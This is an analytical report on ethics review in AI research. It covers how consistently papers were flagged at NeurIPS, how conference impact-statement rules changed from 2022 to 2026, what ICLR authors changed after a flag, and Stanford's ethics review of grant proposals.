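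About 16% of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The difference doesn't show that ethical problems lowered a paper's chances, since some original reviewers had flagged papers simply because they did not like them. Roughly 42 flagged papers were accepted, eight of them conditionally. The other 34 or so appeared at the conference without anyone having to check what their authors had changed.

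### Which papers got flagged

Whether authors had to answer an ethics reviewer depended heavily on chance. Nearly every submission had at least three original reviewers, but NeurIPS found only eight papers that more than one of them had flagged.

The experiment with two committees measured agreement more directly. The chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two committees that didn't know about each other. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists, an overlap that Beygelzimer and colleagues put at a little over 13%.

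This is better than chance, since two committees flagging that many papers at random would share, on average, fewer than one. It is still much worse than their agreement on which papers to accept, which is itself known to be poor, as one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Because flags are rarer than acceptances, a fairer comparison is how far disagreement falls below the rate that random decisions would produce. Beygelzimer and colleagues give 35% for acceptance. The same calculation gives about 11% for flags, but that figure is very rough because it depends on three papers.

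Some papers were flagged by mistake because the organisers had accidentally listed plagiarism as an ethical issue on the review form, when it should have gone straight to the program chairs. Reviewers also failed to flag some papers that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices, which the organisers found late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords. Unnecessary flags continued the next year. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them.

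The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. NeurIPS reported that at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, and that in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did see one. So the two disagreed on about 26% of papers, while both saw an issue in 39% and both saw none in 35%. If they had flagged issues at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about half. However, they may have influenced each other, because they joined the discussion of each paper.

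Reviewers seem to have agreed less about whether authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer indicated that the authors had not, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought they had. These numbers are hard to trust, because if both reviewers saw no issue in 35% of papers, then in at least 17% some reviewer must have ticked both that there was no issue and that the authors had failed to acknowledge it. Some of the apparent disagreement probably comes from a confusing form. Reviewers differed over whether there was an issue at all. Bengio and colleagues had expected people to differ over how severe an issue was, and had called such differences natural and potentially productive.

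Liu and colleagues give a much higher figure for consistency, 89.6% (86 of the 96 reviews), but by consistency they mean that the ethics reviewer addressed what the original reviewer had flagged. They counted an ethics review as consistent if it mentioned even one of several flagged issues, or if the original reviewer gave no reason for the flag. They do not report how many flags had no reason given.

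Liu and colleagues conclude that communication between the two kinds of reviewer was usually effective, but the figure supports this only loosely. It doesn't measure whether the right papers reached an ethics reviewer, because every paper in the sample had already reached one. If one committee flagged a paper for privacy and the other saw nothing wrong with it, the paper would still count as consistent as long as the ethics reviewer mentioned privacy.

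## What the study recommended and what followed, 2022 to 2026

Liu and colleagues ended their study with advice for authors. Their counts support some of it better than the rest.

The best-supported advice is to describe specific steps for reducing harm. Few impact statements included such steps, and most ethics reviewers did not ask for them. Liu and colleagues found that authors who proposed steps tended to leave the work for later or suggest measures too broad to carry out.

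Authors should also consider harm from well-meaning users. The statements repeatedly mentioned a few misuses, such as disinformation and surveillance, in which someone intends the damage. Malicious and well-meaning users call for different remedies. Withholding code may stop a criminal, but a hospital that applies a model to the wrong patients needs a clearer account of the model's limits.

Liu and colleagues want authors to cover whatever is specific to their own paper first, and then to say when a harm is common to a whole subfield. They accept that authors may fear repeating others or attracting undue blame, but argue that discussing recurring problems would move the community towards solving them. That is possible, but readers might start skipping these discussions if many papers include the same paragraph on deepfakes.

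Liu and colleagues also ask authors who claim that benefits outweigh harms to support the claim with evidence. They write that "several authors" made such claims, though they had counted only two. They prefer the example of an author who mentions a grave risk, such as help with chemical weapons, and lets readers judge whether the work was worth it.

Two recommendations have little to do with the findings. Liu and colleagues repeat earlier advice to consider impact at the start of a project, while the research question can still change, although finished statements don't show when authors began thinking about harm. They also ask for less jargon, so that ethics reviewers and researchers in other subfields can follow. They did not measure jargon, but they suggest that other researchers do so.

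### NeurIPS rules since 2022

Liu and colleagues presented the study in August 2022, probably too late to affect that year's rules. The 2022 ethics review chairs, Luccioni and colleagues, describe updated guidelines for ethics reviewers, a list of withdrawn datasets and the first draft of a code of ethics. They praise several retrospective studies, including one on the move to the checklist, but do not credit any study with a particular change.

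NeurIPS published the finished Code of Ethics in 2023. That year it also began requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. This requirement more likely came from the work of Luccioni and colleagues than from the 2022 study. They had reported that over 112 flags came with no explanation, and had relayed a suggestion to make the comment box compulsory.

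In its review of that year's process, NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of submissions with a flag had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77%, and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The main-track rate hardly moved, from 3.5% to 3.2%. The large drop was in the datasets and benchmarks track, from 25% to 11%. Luccioni and colleagues had found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of the 81 papers flagged in that track in 2022, so reviewers may simply have made fewer mistaken flags. (The counts are uncertain too, as NeurIPS later put the 2022 figure for that track at 112.)

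The 2026 rules match the study on several points, but this does not show that the study influenced them. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lists concrete mitigations, such as licences that state a model's intended use and controlled access to models with a high risk of misuse. But NeurIPS had already encouraged authors to discuss mitigation in 2021. The handbook also bars the use of datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them, which would have settled the argument over Tiny Images.

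Authors must still complete the checklist, but they don't need a separate section on broader impacts. Under the checklist's guidelines, they should consider harms from a technology when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. This includes harms caused by well-meaning users, as Liu and colleagues wanted, but the wording may be older than their study.

The guidelines take the opposite approach to harms common to a subfield. A paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks does not need to point out that the algorithm could help people make deepfakes faster. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, which presents a way to measure neural networks' hidden tendency toward simple solutions. They answered "N/A" to the checklist question about impacts and explained that their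 method "shares the many risks of advancing AI", but that none of these risks are specific to their work.

This is a candid version of the subfield argument. Strictly, "N/A" was the wrong answer, because under the guidelines it means that the work has no societal impact. One paper cannot show how common such answers are, but researchers could now find out, because NeurIPS has authors publish the checklist with the final paper, and those who answer "no" or "N/A" should explain why. Someone repeating the study could read why authors left harm out, whereas Liu and colleagues counted such authors as having no statement.

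Repeating the study's analysis of ethics reviews would be harder. Under its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers, but publishes the ordinary reviews automatically. In 2021 both kinds were public for every accepted paper. A new sample would include only the ethics reviews that authors chose to publish, and would probably leave out the most serious criticism. NeurIPS wants to limit "exposure risks", and there is a fair case for this, since many flags turn out to be mistaken.

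### ICML's ready-made sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the largest in the field, requires an impact statement. Its 2026 call for papers excludes the statement from the eight-page limit, so authors do not have to cut an experiment to make room.

ICML also supplies a sentence for authors whose paper raises only the well-established consequences of advancing machine learning. They may write that their work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This wording comes from the template's instructions, which Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) left in full in their preprint *Tool-Genesis*, where their own statement should have gone. ICML encourages authors to think about whether more is needed, and warns that the statement will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review.

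With this sentence, a theorist with nothing to add can say so in a few seconds, and readers don't have to get through a paragraph of invented consequences, which some authors resented having to write in 2020. It is also more honest than the sentence NeurIPS supplied that year, because authors can use it without denying that consequences exist.

The drawback is that ICML accepts the subfield argument without requiring authors to make it. If a harm is well established, no individual author has to discuss it, however much the paper adds to it. The exemption would be easier to defend if authors had to cite an existing discussion of the harm. This would take one more line and let readers check whether the harm is well established.

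### Optional and compulsory statements

Far fewer NeurIPS authors wrote an impact statement once it became optional, so requiring statements clearly gets more authors to write them. It is harder to establish whether the requirement makes them think about the impact of their work.

In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) reviewed two music technology conferences with opposite rules. The International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) gives authors an optional extra page for an ethics statement. In 2024, 37 of its 133 papers (28%) included one. In six of these, the authors wrote only that a review board had approved the project, and in two more they did not discuss the ethical effects of their own work. In the other 29 (22% of all papers), they discussed possible harm, most often copyright infringement.

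The conference New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires a statement. Of its 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025, 49 had one, but few of the authors discussed anything beyond funding and how they had recruited participants.

The NIME statements don't show that compulsion produces empty text, because NIME's instructions cover different topics. They mention funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, but not harm to society, and authors mostly wrote about the topics listed. Barnett and colleagues also note that NIME authors often discuss ethical questions elsewhere in the paper. A fair test would give two similar groups of authors the same question and make answering it compulsory for only one group.

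Employers may also influence what ethics statements discuss. Barnett and colleagues looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of these discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 substantive ISMIR statements. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of raising the subject.

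Liu and colleagues recommend a compulsory extra page for the impact statement, with good examples in the call for papers. To make the statement less of an afterthought, they also suggest that conferences could collect it a week before the paper, when authors register their abstracts, although the research is nearly always finished by then.

### What authors changed after a flag

The NeurIPS authors who agreed to changes in 2021 were still hoping for acceptance. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what authors do once the pressure to win acceptance is gone. They studied ICLR because it makes every submission and its reviews public, even for rejected papers.

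Among 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these and read each likely pair to confirm that both came from the same project, which left 446 resubmissions. For each one, they found the original concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

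| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Methods include data, models and experiments, and procedures include consent, oversight and access to data. Authors had changed their methods, procedures or both in 76 cases (17%). For example, some had removed information that identified people, added safety tests or obtained approval from a review board.

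Only 17% of the 446 flagged teams made real changes, but some of the others may have had nothing to fix, since a flag is one reviewer's judgment and may be mistaken. If about a quarter of the flags were groundless, as at NeurIPS in 2022, about 110 teams had no problem to address, and the share with real changes would rise to about 23% of the remaining teams.

Rewording may also have been what the reviewer wanted, since ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 mostly asked for additions to the paper. Authors probably did as asked in some of the 153 reworded papers and only softened a claim in others.

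Other problems with the data could make the figure too high or too low. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag are missing, so the count may understate the effect of flags. But projects also change between submissions, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag. The four researchers who sorted the papers met regularly to calibrate their labels but do not report how often they agreed.

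Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to learn why authors made the changes they did. Authors often made partial concessions during review that were missing from the later version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. An author with limited time before the next deadline would understandably start with the technical objections.

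Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several criticisms as fair but thought the main one was about presentation. That researcher's team cut the disputed aspect and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, though it also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third had left the methods and results essentially unchanged and compared review to a "coin flip". Three interviews are too few to represent the field, but the coin flip comparison reasonably describes ethics flags, since two NeurIPS committees rarely flagged the same paper.

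Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors should confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. At present, new reviewers may never learn of the earlier concern. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, because the search could reveal who wrote the paper. Under the proposal, an independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern without passing the earlier review to the other reviewers or the area chair.

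This would give authors some protection from a mistaken flag that followed their paper from one submission to the next, though it would depend on their honesty. A false answer would be fairly easy to catch using ICLR's public records, but at a conference that keeps its ethics reviews private, there would be no public record to check it against.

Nishi and colleagues also suggest a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection and experiments.

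### Review before the research begins

Stanford University has run an ethics review early in the research process since 2020. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe making it a condition for receiving certain AI grants from the university. Luccioni and colleagues say that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind cited the NeurIPS ethics review as an impetus for their own reviews. The link looks weak for Stanford, because Bernstein and colleagues describe the NeurIPS requirement as worthwhile but too late in the research, and say they took inspiration from Microsoft's programme, which dates from 2013.

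At Stanford, researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project will apply them. Bernstein and colleagues added the mitigation part after finding that applicants named a problem and then argued that it was unlikely. NeurIPS authors had done much the same, but Stanford could withhold the money until applicants gave a better answer.

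The funder first selects proposals on merit. At least two faculty members then read each one, including one from the project's broad field and one from a different discipline. They may approve it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The funder makes the final decision.

One team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that the system could score well by focusing on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those at risk of dropping out. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutor to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity.

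Some commitments were weaker. The panel asked another team, which was developing sensors to detect stress at work, how it would stop oppressive employers from misusing them. The team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, and the panel accepted this.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16, including all six of the large ones. It eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panelists raised ethical issues that the researchers had missed, even though the researchers had to write about harm.

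In a survey, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project. According to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* website, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again, though some only if required. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, one of whom had reorganised the project around privacy. Six more expected an effect, but it was too early to identify one. Another said the advice might have helped if it had come before the data were collected.

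These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review and had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. The 58% therefore cannot be compared with the 17% from ICLR, which comes from comparing papers.

Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the grants, reports that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million by November 2024. Misuse came up in 61% of projects, while only 14% of the 2021 NeurIPS statements mentioned malicious users. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method, since Stanford prompts researchers with questions and also counts risks that panelists add. Stanford HAI does not report a new test of whether projects changed.

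The review would be hard to copy at a conference. Stanford reviewed around 35 proposals a year, while NeurIPS received 12,345 main-track submissions in 2023. The review also depends on researchers needing the university's money, so it does not cover the company laboratories that produce much of the most influential work. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting something their researchers want, such as permission to hire.
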